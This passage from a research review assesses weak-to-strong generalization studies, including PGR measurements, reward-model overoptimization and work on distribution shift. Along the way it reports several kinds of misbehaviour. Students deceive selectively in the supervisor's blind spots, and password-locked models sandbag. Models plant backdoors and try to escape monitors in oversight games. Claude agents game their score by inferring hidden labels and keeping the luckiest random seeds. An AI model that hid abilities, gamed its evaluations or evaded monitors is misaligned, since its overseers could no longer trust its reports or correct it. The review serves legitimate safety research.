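Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested that weakness in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In one experiment, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and added a distraction to it, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. In another experiment, political statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning,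 and the prompt specified which of the two the model should judge. Most methods picked up political leaning, the more prominent feature, regardless of the prompt.

Performance also fell when almost all the training examples had the same correct label, or when some questions had no definite answer. No method was reliable across these challenges, not even those trained on correct labels for easy questions. Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues used a method that takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work.

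Common benchmarks tend to have balanced labels and clear answers, and truth is often the most prominent difference between the examples. They may therefore make elicitation look easier than it is, even when no answers have leaked. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in the original language tasks, and they report that some related confidence losses gave poor results when the data was highly unbalanced.

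### Skills learned through reinforcement learning

Many reasoning models now acquire part of their ability through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and training reinforces the successful attempts. The reasoning behind a correct answer need not resemble anything a person has written, so it seems to be the kind of skill that worried Burns and colleagues, one that people haven't demonstrated.

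It is unclear how much of that skill is new. Wen and colleagues cite research in which pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the same models did after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly make existing abilities more reliable, in which case today's reasoning models differ less from the original students than they seem to. But a model given enough attempts can also get some answers right by luck, and longer or more varied training could still produce new skills.

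Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a weak-to-strong experiment with reasoning models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5-billion-parameter weak teacher's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 28.5 to 51.3. The student, R1-Distill-7B, already scored 56.7, but fell to about 50 when trained to match the teacher's choices on the student's own attempts.

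They then tried transferring only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. For each possible next step, they compared how likely the teacher was to choose it before and after that training:

shift = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

They rewarded the student for choosing steps with a positive shift, while a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. The student's score rose to 63.1.

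An invented example shows how the two approaches can have opposite effects. Suppose a problem has one good first step and one bad one. Reinforcement learning raises the teacher's probability of choosing the good step from 20% to 40%, while the student already chooses it 50% of the time. Copying the teacher would lower the student's probability to 40%. Applying the teacher's shift to the student, with the penalty at a strength of 1, would instead double the weight on the good step and multiply the weight on the bad one by 0.75 (the teacher's drop from 80% to 60%). The student would then choose the good step about 73% of the time.

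Plain copying failed in a similar way in the chess results, where the student also lost ability it had before training. Both cases suggest that when a student is already better at a task than its weak supervisor, the supervisor's final answers can be the wrong thing to learn from. What the supervisor learned may still be useful if researchers can separate it from the supervisor's limitations.

But Feng and colleagues' experiment doesn't remove the leakage problem. R1-Distill-7B had already seen many demonstrations, because its developers trained it on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The teacher also improved by learning from problems with checkable answers, which a human supervising superhuman work wouldn't have.

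A more direct test could use an invented game that appears nowhere in the pretraining data. Researchers would train one copy of a model through self-play and another on records of the first copy's games, until both played equally well. A weak player would then label positions as winning or losing, and the researchers would fine-tune both copies on those labels. If the self-taught copy then judged positions less accurately than the other copy, that would be evidence that skills are harder to elicit when nobody has demonstrated them.

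## Cooperative students, optimization pressure and the size of the gap

Copying and leakage, the two named disanalogies, can make a student look more accurate than it would be in the future case. Burns and colleagues' alignment plan also makes three assumptions that an accuracy test does not check. It assumes that the student has no goals of its own, that whatever researchers elicit from it will hold up when another model trains against it, and that the gap between supervisor and student is moderate. The first assumption matters more than copying or leakage for anyone deciding whether to trust a student. If the student does have its own goals, its test score can be accurate and still give no information about how it behaves outside the test.

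### Students with goals of their own

The students in the original experiment were base models, which Burns and colleagues expected to be capable without pursuing long-term goals. When such a student answers wrongly, it probably lacks the knowledge, has not learned to apply it to the task, or is copying its supervisor. A student with goals could also answer wrongly to serve those goals, and could limit those wrong answers to cases where nobody would notice.

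Suppose people can check 80% of a model's code reviews. One model is right on 90% of the reviews people can check and 90% of the rest. Another is also right on 90% of the reviews people can check, but deliberately approves dangerous code in the rest. Supervisors would measure the same accuracy for both models. An experimenter with a full answer key could tell them apart, unless the second model recognised that the test had an answer key and behaved well throughout.

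A high PGR from a base model is evidence that weak labels can elicit knowledge from a model that doesn't resist. Repeating the experiment with more datasets or larger base models would not show how a resisting model responds. Assuming that the student is a base model also leaves out any model that gains its best skills through reinforcement learning, because that model is no longer a base model when people start to supervise it.

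### Errors in the supervisor's blind spots

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for selective misbehaviour in weak-to-strong training. In their first experiments, which used models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, a student learned from a weaker model which of two replies was less harmful. The researchers used 4,000 comparisons to train the weak model, 4,000 for it to label, and 4,000 for testing.

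Each student trained once on the weak labels alone and once with a conflicting goal added. In one version, training rewarded the student for strengthening any preference it already had for a harmful reply. In the other, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues then examined the questions that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. They counted a model as knowing the answer to a question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their deception score is

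new errors on questions that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't / all new errors

If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.3. All measured scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor. Scores were higher with stronger students and weaker supervisors. The same pattern appeared in language models trained directly on preferences, including Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

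Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as deception because they think a well-behaved student would give up accuracy on these questions last. However, a student that made new errors at random would also have a positive score. If these questions made up 30% of those it had previously answered correctly, its expected score would be 0.3. Yang and colleagues partly address this by showing that, with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of these questions as students became stronger. They conclude that stronger models are probably more inclined to deceive.

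But the weak model's labels may offer a simpler explanation. By definition, every question the weak model gets wrong counts as one it doesn't know, so its misleading labels all fall in its blind spots. A student trained on those labels is likely to be less confident in its answers there, which makes them easier for a second goal to change. The student's errors would then be concentrated in the supervisor's blind spots even if the student could not tell which questions those were.

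Yang and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels that the weak model got right with high confidence, but the deception scores did not improve. They suggest that students may work out what their supervisors know in subtler ways. The simpler explanation can also account for this result. The filtering removes all training examples from the blind spots, so nothing preserves the student's judgements of harm there while it learns to be helpful.

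Students made errors in the same region even without a conflicting goal, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in that case. They also ran each experiment only once because of the cost. Their results are better evidence about where conflicting goals do damage than about students' intentions. Errors in that region are worrying whatever their cause, because a supervisor is least able to notice errors on questions it can't answer.

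*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) also uses "deception" for a measure that doesn't involve intent. The measure is the share of a student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong while the weak model is unsure. With a margin of 0.1, for example, an error counts if the student scores the correct reply below 0.4 and the weak model scores it between 0.4 and 0.6.

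They tested four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two preference datasets. Of the statistical quantities they examined, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with this measure. Some of that association may follow from how the measure is defined, since a model whose scores vary widely has more chances to be confidently wrong. An overconfident model with no goals could also do badly on the measure.

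### Students trained to underperform

Researchers can study a resisting student more directly by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to perform below their ability on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. By adding the password, the researchers could measure what a model was hiding.

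A second team received five models without knowing which underperformed. It classified only one correctly when it could not train the models, and two when it could. Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model. It also improved some of the ordinary models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

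This is encouraging for elicitation, but the demonstrations were correct, and during the game they came from a stronger model. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor is weaker than the student and often wrong. Training on its wrong labels might even reinforce the underperformance, because it rewards the student for bad answers.

People could write correct demonstrations of easier tasks and hope that training on them also restores performance on superhuman tasks. But in Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training models on tasks where they were not underperforming did not restore their performance on tasks where they were. Taylor and colleagues also warn that full performance may be easier to elicit from models trained to underperform without a password than from models that underperform in pursuit of a goal.

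Reinforcement learning may be a less dependable way to restore performance. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform selectively could resist reinforcement learning while still doing well on related tasks.

An underperforming student could also distort PGR by lowering the measured ceiling. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and the large model could score 90%, but the model holds back even when trained on correct labels, so the measured ceiling is 70%. If the student scores 65%, PGR is 5/10, or 0.5. With the true ceiling of 90%, it would be 5/30, or about 0.17. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that training on correct labels would prevent this in password-locked models, but they don't show whether it would also work on a model that has its own reasons for holding back.

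### Why an accurate reward model can still fail

Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and did not train an assistant against them. They write that an ability elicited from a superhuman model would ideally be robust enough to use as a reward model. At the other extreme, people might only ask the model individual questions, which would test its robustness much less.

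An invented example shows why accuracy isn't enough. A reward model picks the better of two ordinary replies 95% of the time, but gives its highest score to any reply that cites an impressive but nonexistent study. The assistant initially writes such a reply once in 1,000 attempts, so the flaw affects about 0.2% of the test comparisons and barely changes measured accuracy.

If the developer generates multiple replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it cites an invented study is about 1% with 10 replies, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring replies more common as training continues. The reward model's accuracy on the original test stays the same throughout.

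This is called overoptimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a case where the reward model's score keeps improving while the actual quality of the replies eventually falls. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a stronger "gold-standard" reward model in place of true human preferences. They found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower the gold-standard score.

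Developers can respond by collecting new labels on the assistant's latest replies and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests this in simulations that also use a gold-standard reward model. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three, and no method eliminated it.

Even this partial success requires a gold standard that correctly identifies bad replies. If a person can't tell that a cited study is invented, more labels from that person won't correct the reward model. A weak-to-strong version of the test would have to take all the new labels from the weak supervisor and use the gold standard only to measure the result.

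In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, human approval rose although answers barely became more accurate, which seemed to show the same failure with real people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and that these bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The reported falls in evaluators' accuracy are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The simulations with gold-standard reward models do not depend on this experiment.

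An accurate reward model can also teach poorly even when the assistant doesn't exploit it. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks replies, not on how far apart their scores are. A model that scores three replies 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may rank them perfectly but give the assistant almost no incentive to improve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow in this way, and that a much less accurate one can sometimes teach faster. It adds that more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit, so a higher PGR on reward modelling would still be useful.

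In two of their four setups, Osooli and colleagues took the step that the original study left out. They trained a second reward model on weak labels and then trained the strong model against it with reinforcement learning. They evaluated the result on existing pairs of replies that people had compared. This can reveal confident errors on those pairs, but not whether the model has started to write new kinds of replies that exploit the reward model.

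Their theory has a similar limit. It gives an upper bound on the student's error:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

Error and misfit (the student's disagreement with the supervisor) are average squared differences, as in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09, under Osooli and colleagues' bound. Under the stricter conditions of Charikar and colleagues' theorem, it is at most 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03. Disagreement with the supervisor guarantees an improvement only under those stricter conditions. Osooli and colleagues' bound also covers only replies drawn from the weak model, and an optimized assistant may write very different ones.

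Whether reinforcement learning on weak signals works may depend on the student's earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested versions of a small Llama 3.2 model with three kinds of weak supervision. Training that started from the base model failed in most settings. The model learned substantially only if it had first trained on written-out reasoning, and it needed further pretraining on relevant material to succeed in all three settings. Burns and colleagues' results with base models therefore may not predict how well weak supervision works in reinforcement learning, even when the student doesn't exploit the reward.

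### How far apart supervisor and student can be

The gap Burns and colleagues plan for is perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. This measure is hard to apply to people, who have no pretraining compute. Researchers have to estimate the gap between a person and a model from how well each performs, and it may be small on one task and enormous on another.

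The original study's clearest warning about wide gaps comes from chess, where PGR fell as the student grew. When students were trained directly on weak labels, their accuracy also levelled off as the gap widened. But with bootstrapping through two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student.

Burns and colleagues explain that bootstrapping replaces one large step, where PGR is low, with several small ones, where it is higher. On the language tasks and in reward modelling, PGR was about the same or higher across larger gaps, so they had less reason to expect a benefit. In an invented example, the first supervisor scores 40%, and the three larger models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%.

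| PGR over one large step | PGR at each small step | Final score, direct | Final score, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 43% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 43% | 46% |

The first row resembles chess, where small steps worked much better. The last row resembles reward modelling, where PGR was low at every gap size. The arithmetic predicts a small gain there, but Burns and colleagues saw none in their preliminary experiments. One possible reason is that they measured PGR with supervisors trained on correct labels. In a chain, every supervisor after the first is trained on weak labels, and its errors may be easier for the next model to copy.

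Later experiments also gave mixed results on the size gap between supervisor and student. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But larger students also made better use of weak supervision. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a 3-billion-parameter supervisor than a 3-billion-parameter student did from a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor.

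When Yang and colleagues trained students directly on preferences, the students of the two weakest GPT-2 supervisors did worse than those supervisors. Passing the supervision through an intermediate model improved the accuracy of the final student, Mistral-7B, and lowered its deception score. Deception scores were still high enough that Yang and colleagues call the method's effectiveness limited.

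### Oversight against an opponent

All these students were at worst unreliable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the size of the gap matters when the stronger system is trying to defeat its overseer. They had language models play four games against each other and gave each model separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. The chance that the overseer wins is

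1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an opponent 400 points ahead leaves the overseer with about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They proposed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises roughly in a straight line, and levels off once more intelligence no longer helps. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight with the best number of intermediate systems would succeed against a system 400 general Elo points stronger.

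| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. It is encouraging, though, that more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In the code game, capable models gained more as attackers than as reviewers because they wrote working backdoors more often, though these backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

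Intermediate systems help only when the game favours the overseer at equal general ability. Oversight through them works only if every step succeeds. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game at equal ability, and each side gains one point of skill in the game per point of its general Elo. A system 400 general points stronger is then an even match, so direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate system halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Without the initial advantage, direct oversight succeeds only 9% of the time, and two steps lower this to 6%.

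Bootstrapping is less forgiving in Engels and colleagues' game model than in chess, because a single failure breaks the chain. In chess, an imperfect intermediate model passes on some errors but can still improve the final student. The chess version is the better guide if the first assumption holds, that the student has no goals of its own, and intermediate systems are honest but mistaken. If one of them might be working against its overseer, the game model is more informative.

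The percentages are also rough. Engels and colleagues prompted models to misbehave instead of training them to, and many of the hidden flaws in the code game would have been obvious to a person. They also treated the steps as independent, although a compromised intermediate system could make later failures more likely. There is no established conversion between 400 Elo points and orders of magnitude of compute, so we can't tell from the estimates whether a gap of four orders of magnitude would be safe.

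## Whether methods found with small models carry over

Nobody can yet test whether a method that raises PGR will still work when people supervise a superhuman system. Researchers can, however, test whether it works with other models, on other data and at larger scales. Although a method that passes those tests could still fail with a superhuman system, a method that fails when researchers merely switch to a different language model is unlikely to work after the much larger change from small models to people as supervisors.

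### How correct labels guide the search

Researchers also use ground truth to decide which methods to keep. They try a loss function, compute PGR, change a setting and compute PGR again, as Burns and colleagues did many times. Supervisors of a superhuman system could not do this because they would lack the ground truth needed to compute PGR.

Picking the variant with the highest score also tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose researchers try 100 variants of a method that all have a true PGR of 0.20, and noise gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 100 will typically score about 0.33, but on fresh data it would probably score about 0.20.

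Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, which gave some protection against this. But the held-out tasks were public benchmarks in the same yes-or-no format as the others, and GPT-4 shared its architecture and pretraining data with the smaller models. They also used correct labels to choose which methods to run on the held-out test.

Future developers would have to search for methods on tasks that people can check, then use the best one on tasks that people can't. This works only if methods carry over from the first kind of task to the second, and no method in the original study worked in every setting.

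### A replication with open models

In EleutherAI's replication, the supervisor (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and the student (Llama 3 8B) came from different developers, so they had less in common than those in the original study. EleutherAI decided when to stop training by checking each student against held-out weak labels, which a future supervisor would also have. It left out four of its 25 datasets because all the models were nearly perfect on them.

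The basic effect appeared on the other 21, but attempts to strengthen it mostly failed. In one attempt, the student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. In other attempts, EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal features and used them to replace the weak labels or to discard the 10% that looked most doubtful. These methods generally did worse than training on the unmodified weak labels.

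The confidence loss was the only method that showed signs of helping. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, it would win on at least 16 only about 1% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that it tended to fall behind on the other five datasets by more than it gained on the 16.

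Burns and colleagues reported a large improvement at much wider compute gaps, so this doesn't contradict their finding. If pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size, as EleutherAI assumes, a student with 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor has about 256 times the compute, a gap of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The confidence loss made little difference at gaps of that size in the original study too. Someone who tested the method only on a pair of models like this would probably have dropped it.

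EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student model knows about these tasks. It also concludes that people supervising a superhuman model would need a "validation set" to check that the model had generalized as they intended, and that this set would have to be more reliable than ordinary human labels.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a much larger search in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, instead of human researchers, looked for ways to raise PGR. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

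Each agent had its own workspace, and all of them shared their findings and code. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote service that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and did worse, though according to Anthropic they still reached almost three times the human result.

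The agents' PGR of 0.97, against the two researchers' 0.23, took five days, 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

The comparison doesn't separate the quality of the agents' ideas from the amount of searching they did. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours. The people were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones.

One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the labels in which the teacher was most confident, then on all the data at half the learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It involved searching the student's internals for a feature that behaved like a representation of truth, then giving more weight to labels that agreed with that feature.

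The 0.97 isn't a clean estimate of how well the best method would do on new data. The test included examples from datasets the students had not trained on, but the agents saw their test scores throughout the search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. All 800 hours of the search therefore depended on ground-truth labels, even though no agent could read them directly.

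The researchers then applied two of the best methods from the chat task to two new tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking code.

| Method | PGR on chat | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Worse than no gain |

These results are better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks. On code, the best method recovered about half as much of the gap as it had on chat, though this was still twice the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at code than at mathematics. The researchers allowed the methods' settings to be tuned for each new task, so the methods weren't tested entirely unchanged.

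### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, such as choosing the most common answer in mathematics. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to group solutions by the model that had written them, since some models made more mistakes than others. Some agents retrained with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training) and kept the luckiest result. Others inferred some of the correct labels from changes in their score.

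Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to fix the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Ordinary tests on new data can miss this problem. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on separate test sets that were supposed to be different. For example, the most common answer might be correct in both an easy set of problems and a hard one, so a method that picks it would do well on both. That method would be useless on problems where most attempts are wrong in the same way, which is where people would need help.

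### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, using people's judgments of which chat replies were more helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested in this trial the agents' most effective. But the technical report identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, while the best method reached 0.97. If the technical report is right, the trial provides little evidence about the best method.

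The method treats each weak label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives odds of 3 to 1 that reply A is better than reply B, and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this, its choice multiplies the odds of B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The combined odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of A, so the method corrects the teacher's label. If the strong model's odds are only 1.1 to 1 in favour of A, the combined odds favour B, so the method keeps the teacher's label.

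According to Wen and colleagues, the second situation occurred with Sonnet. The base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit those preferences properly, because they only asked the model to answer A or B in a single step. Letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal, but they did not try this.

A less optimistic explanation is that the method depended on something peculiar to the Qwen models or the original chat data. Wen and colleagues accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit such peculiarities. Both explanations could be true, since Qwen's judgments may have been informative on public preference data while Sonnet's were not on production data. Selection could also have contributed, because the agents tried a great many ideas and some of the high-scoring ones probably succeeded partly by luck.

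The trial may also have been too small to detect a useful gain. The technical report gives the improvement in points, not as a PGR. Half a point would be a quarter of a 2-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, but only a fortieth of a 20-point gap.

Weak preferences in the base model are the best-supported immediate cause, since the researchers observed them directly. Researchers could fairly easily test whether better elicitation would have helped by repeating the trial with the model reasoning before it answers, and by running the 0.97 method and the human-tuned baselines on the same data. If all of them failed, the problem would be the data or the scale rather than this one method.

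Besides selecting methods that stop working at scale, a search on small models could reject methods that work only with larger models. Wen and colleagues report that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were not capable enough, but might work with larger ones.

### When the data changes

The choice of data can affect the results as much as the choice of model. In the original study, the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data all came from the same source. Later experiments changed this in two ways.

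In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had supervisors label data unlike their training data. The supervisors learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, then labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. Students trained on those labels did worse than their supervisors on 11 of the 19.

They then tested existing methods on three datasets with more natural changes: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from a different hospital, and satellite images from a different period. The supervisors were versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student was a much stronger pretrained image model.

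| Method | PGR on ImageNet, without a shift | Average PGR on three shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | About 61% | 1.8% |
| Confidence loss | 68.1% | 2.8% |
| Bootstrapping through intermediate models | 55.4% | 6.7% |
| RAVEN, with three supervisors | 66.3% | 16.1% |

Bootstrapping was the worst of these methods without a shift, but it did better than both plain training and the confidence loss when there was one. On the satellite images, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. A researcher who used ImageNet results to choose between bootstrapping and the confidence loss would have picked the worse method for the shifted data.

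RAVEN, Jeon and colleagues' own method, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while training the student. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, so that the student learns the task reasonably well before the weights begin to differ. RAVEN usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without using any ground-truth labels.

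In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in the random seed used to train them, which was enough to make some much better than others on unfamiliar data. A group of people might vary in the same way, but weighting them differently can't correct a mistake they all make.

The shift did less damage with text. With plain training, the strong model still outperformed its supervisor in all of Jeon and colleagues' experiments with language models, including one in which the supervisor learned from Indian medical exam questions and labelled American ones. In Liu and colleagues' theory, a change in the mix of examples can turn a gain into a loss, but it can also just shrink the gain.

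Le and colleagues used the same preference dataset for the supervisor and student and changed only the test, using other datasets meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one on the HelpSteer3 dataset, which of two methods did better depended on the test dataset.

| Test dataset | Gain over supervisor, plain training | Gain over supervisor, confidence loss |
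|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (used in training) | +1.71 points | −2.12 points |
| Anthropic Helpful | +1.46 points | +8.06 points |
| UltraFeedback | +4.80 points | +7.64 points |

The confidence loss did worse than plain training on HelpSteer3 but much better on the other two datasets. But when the same models trained on RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness, it did worse than plain training on all three tests. Averaged over every setting, the two methods were almost equally far from the strong ceiling on unfamiliar data, at 6.27 and 6.37 points.

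Most of that shortfall had little to do with weak supervision. Le and colleagues attribute only about one point of it to the weak labels, because models trained on correct labels from one dataset also did poorly on the others. Better weak-to-strong methods could not remove the rest. The datasets differ in their prompts, reply styles and labellers, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most.

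The paper's own method, ANCHOR, penalizes a student when its internal features move far from those of the original pretrained model. The idea is that training on one dataset can damage features that would be useful on others. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons and reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar data to 5.45 points. With ANCHOR, one Qwen student still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a dataset that the student had not trained on.

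### What refining the labels can't fix

In some methods, the strong model improves the weak labels before training on them. In one of these, label refinement, it reads several questions with weak answers and then writes a new answer to another question. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* whether refinement could ever recover the strong model's full capabilities.

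In their theory, a language model contains several "concepts", or ways of answering, and a question may draw an answer from any of them. Aligning the model changes how often it uses each concept but not the concepts themselves. The weak answers in the prompt help the model to work out which concept people want, but it sometimes gets this wrong. The share of refined answers that come from concept k is

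sum over all k′ of (intended share of k′) × (chance that the model infers k when people want k′)

Suppose a model can answer politely or rudely, and people always want polite answers. If the weak answers lead it to infer politeness 90% of the time, 10% of its refined answers will be rude, no matter how many questions are added. Somerstep and colleagues call this kind of error irreducible. They show that, under their assumptions, training directly on weak labels also leaves an irreducible error, because the student learns the mistakes in the labels.

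Either approach may still be useful. A student with some irreducible error can be much better than its supervisor, though it can't reach the strong ceiling, however many weak labels it gets.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that has no such limit. It separates the strong model's answers into concepts, uses the weak answers only to identify the right concept, and trains the strong model on its own answers from that concept. They tried a simple version with GPT-4o-mini, which had to adopt a particular persona. Training on weak answers made the model less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, whereas the simple version of their procedure did both.

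A persona is an unusually easy case because answers in two different styles form obvious groups. Correct and incorrect proofs may not group so clearly, and the researchers say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The theory also requires the weak version of each concept to resemble the right strong version more than any other. If people's best attempts at a task looked more like a superhuman model's mistakes than its correct answers, the procedure would select the wrong concept.

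### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Another approach discards doubtful labels and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Trust Functions*, a small network learns to predict whether the weak teacher's answer is right. It takes as input the teacher's internal activations after the last word of the answer, which may contain signs of an error not visible in the answer itself. The researchers train this network on a dataset with correct labels, then apply it to a dataset without them. They keep the answers it rates most likely to be right and train the student on those.

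For general knowledge, they trained the network on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to five others. With filtering, training on weak labels was "near-lossless" for five of eight students, meaning the results were statistically indistinguishable from training on the same number of correct labels. A sixth student did significantly better with filtered weak labels than with correct ones.

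Their measure of success, recovery, uses the untrained student as its baseline, as Hase and colleagues' measure does. Results for OLMo2-13B, the largest student in one model family, show how much the choice of baseline matters. Its teacher scored 43.1%.

| Training of the student | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR with the same figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 0.83 |
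| Trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 1.00 |

Random weak labels would look quite successful here if judged by PGR, although the student learned almost nothing from them. Filtering produced nearly as much improvement as correct labels did.

The method also worked with a teacher that could solve only about 4% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. The network learned from an easier set of problems, and the student's AIME score rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% when trained on correct labels. In chess, four of eight students did significantly better than with correct labels, but OLMo2-13B reached only 41.5%, compared with 54.5% with correct labels.

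When a student does better with a teacher's labels than with correct ones, the main reason is the choice of examples. In chess, the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones. The largest student scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% using the teacher's moves and 39.9% using correct moves for randomly chosen puzzles. The trusted puzzles tended to be easier, but choosing random puzzles of similar difficulty helped only the smaller students.

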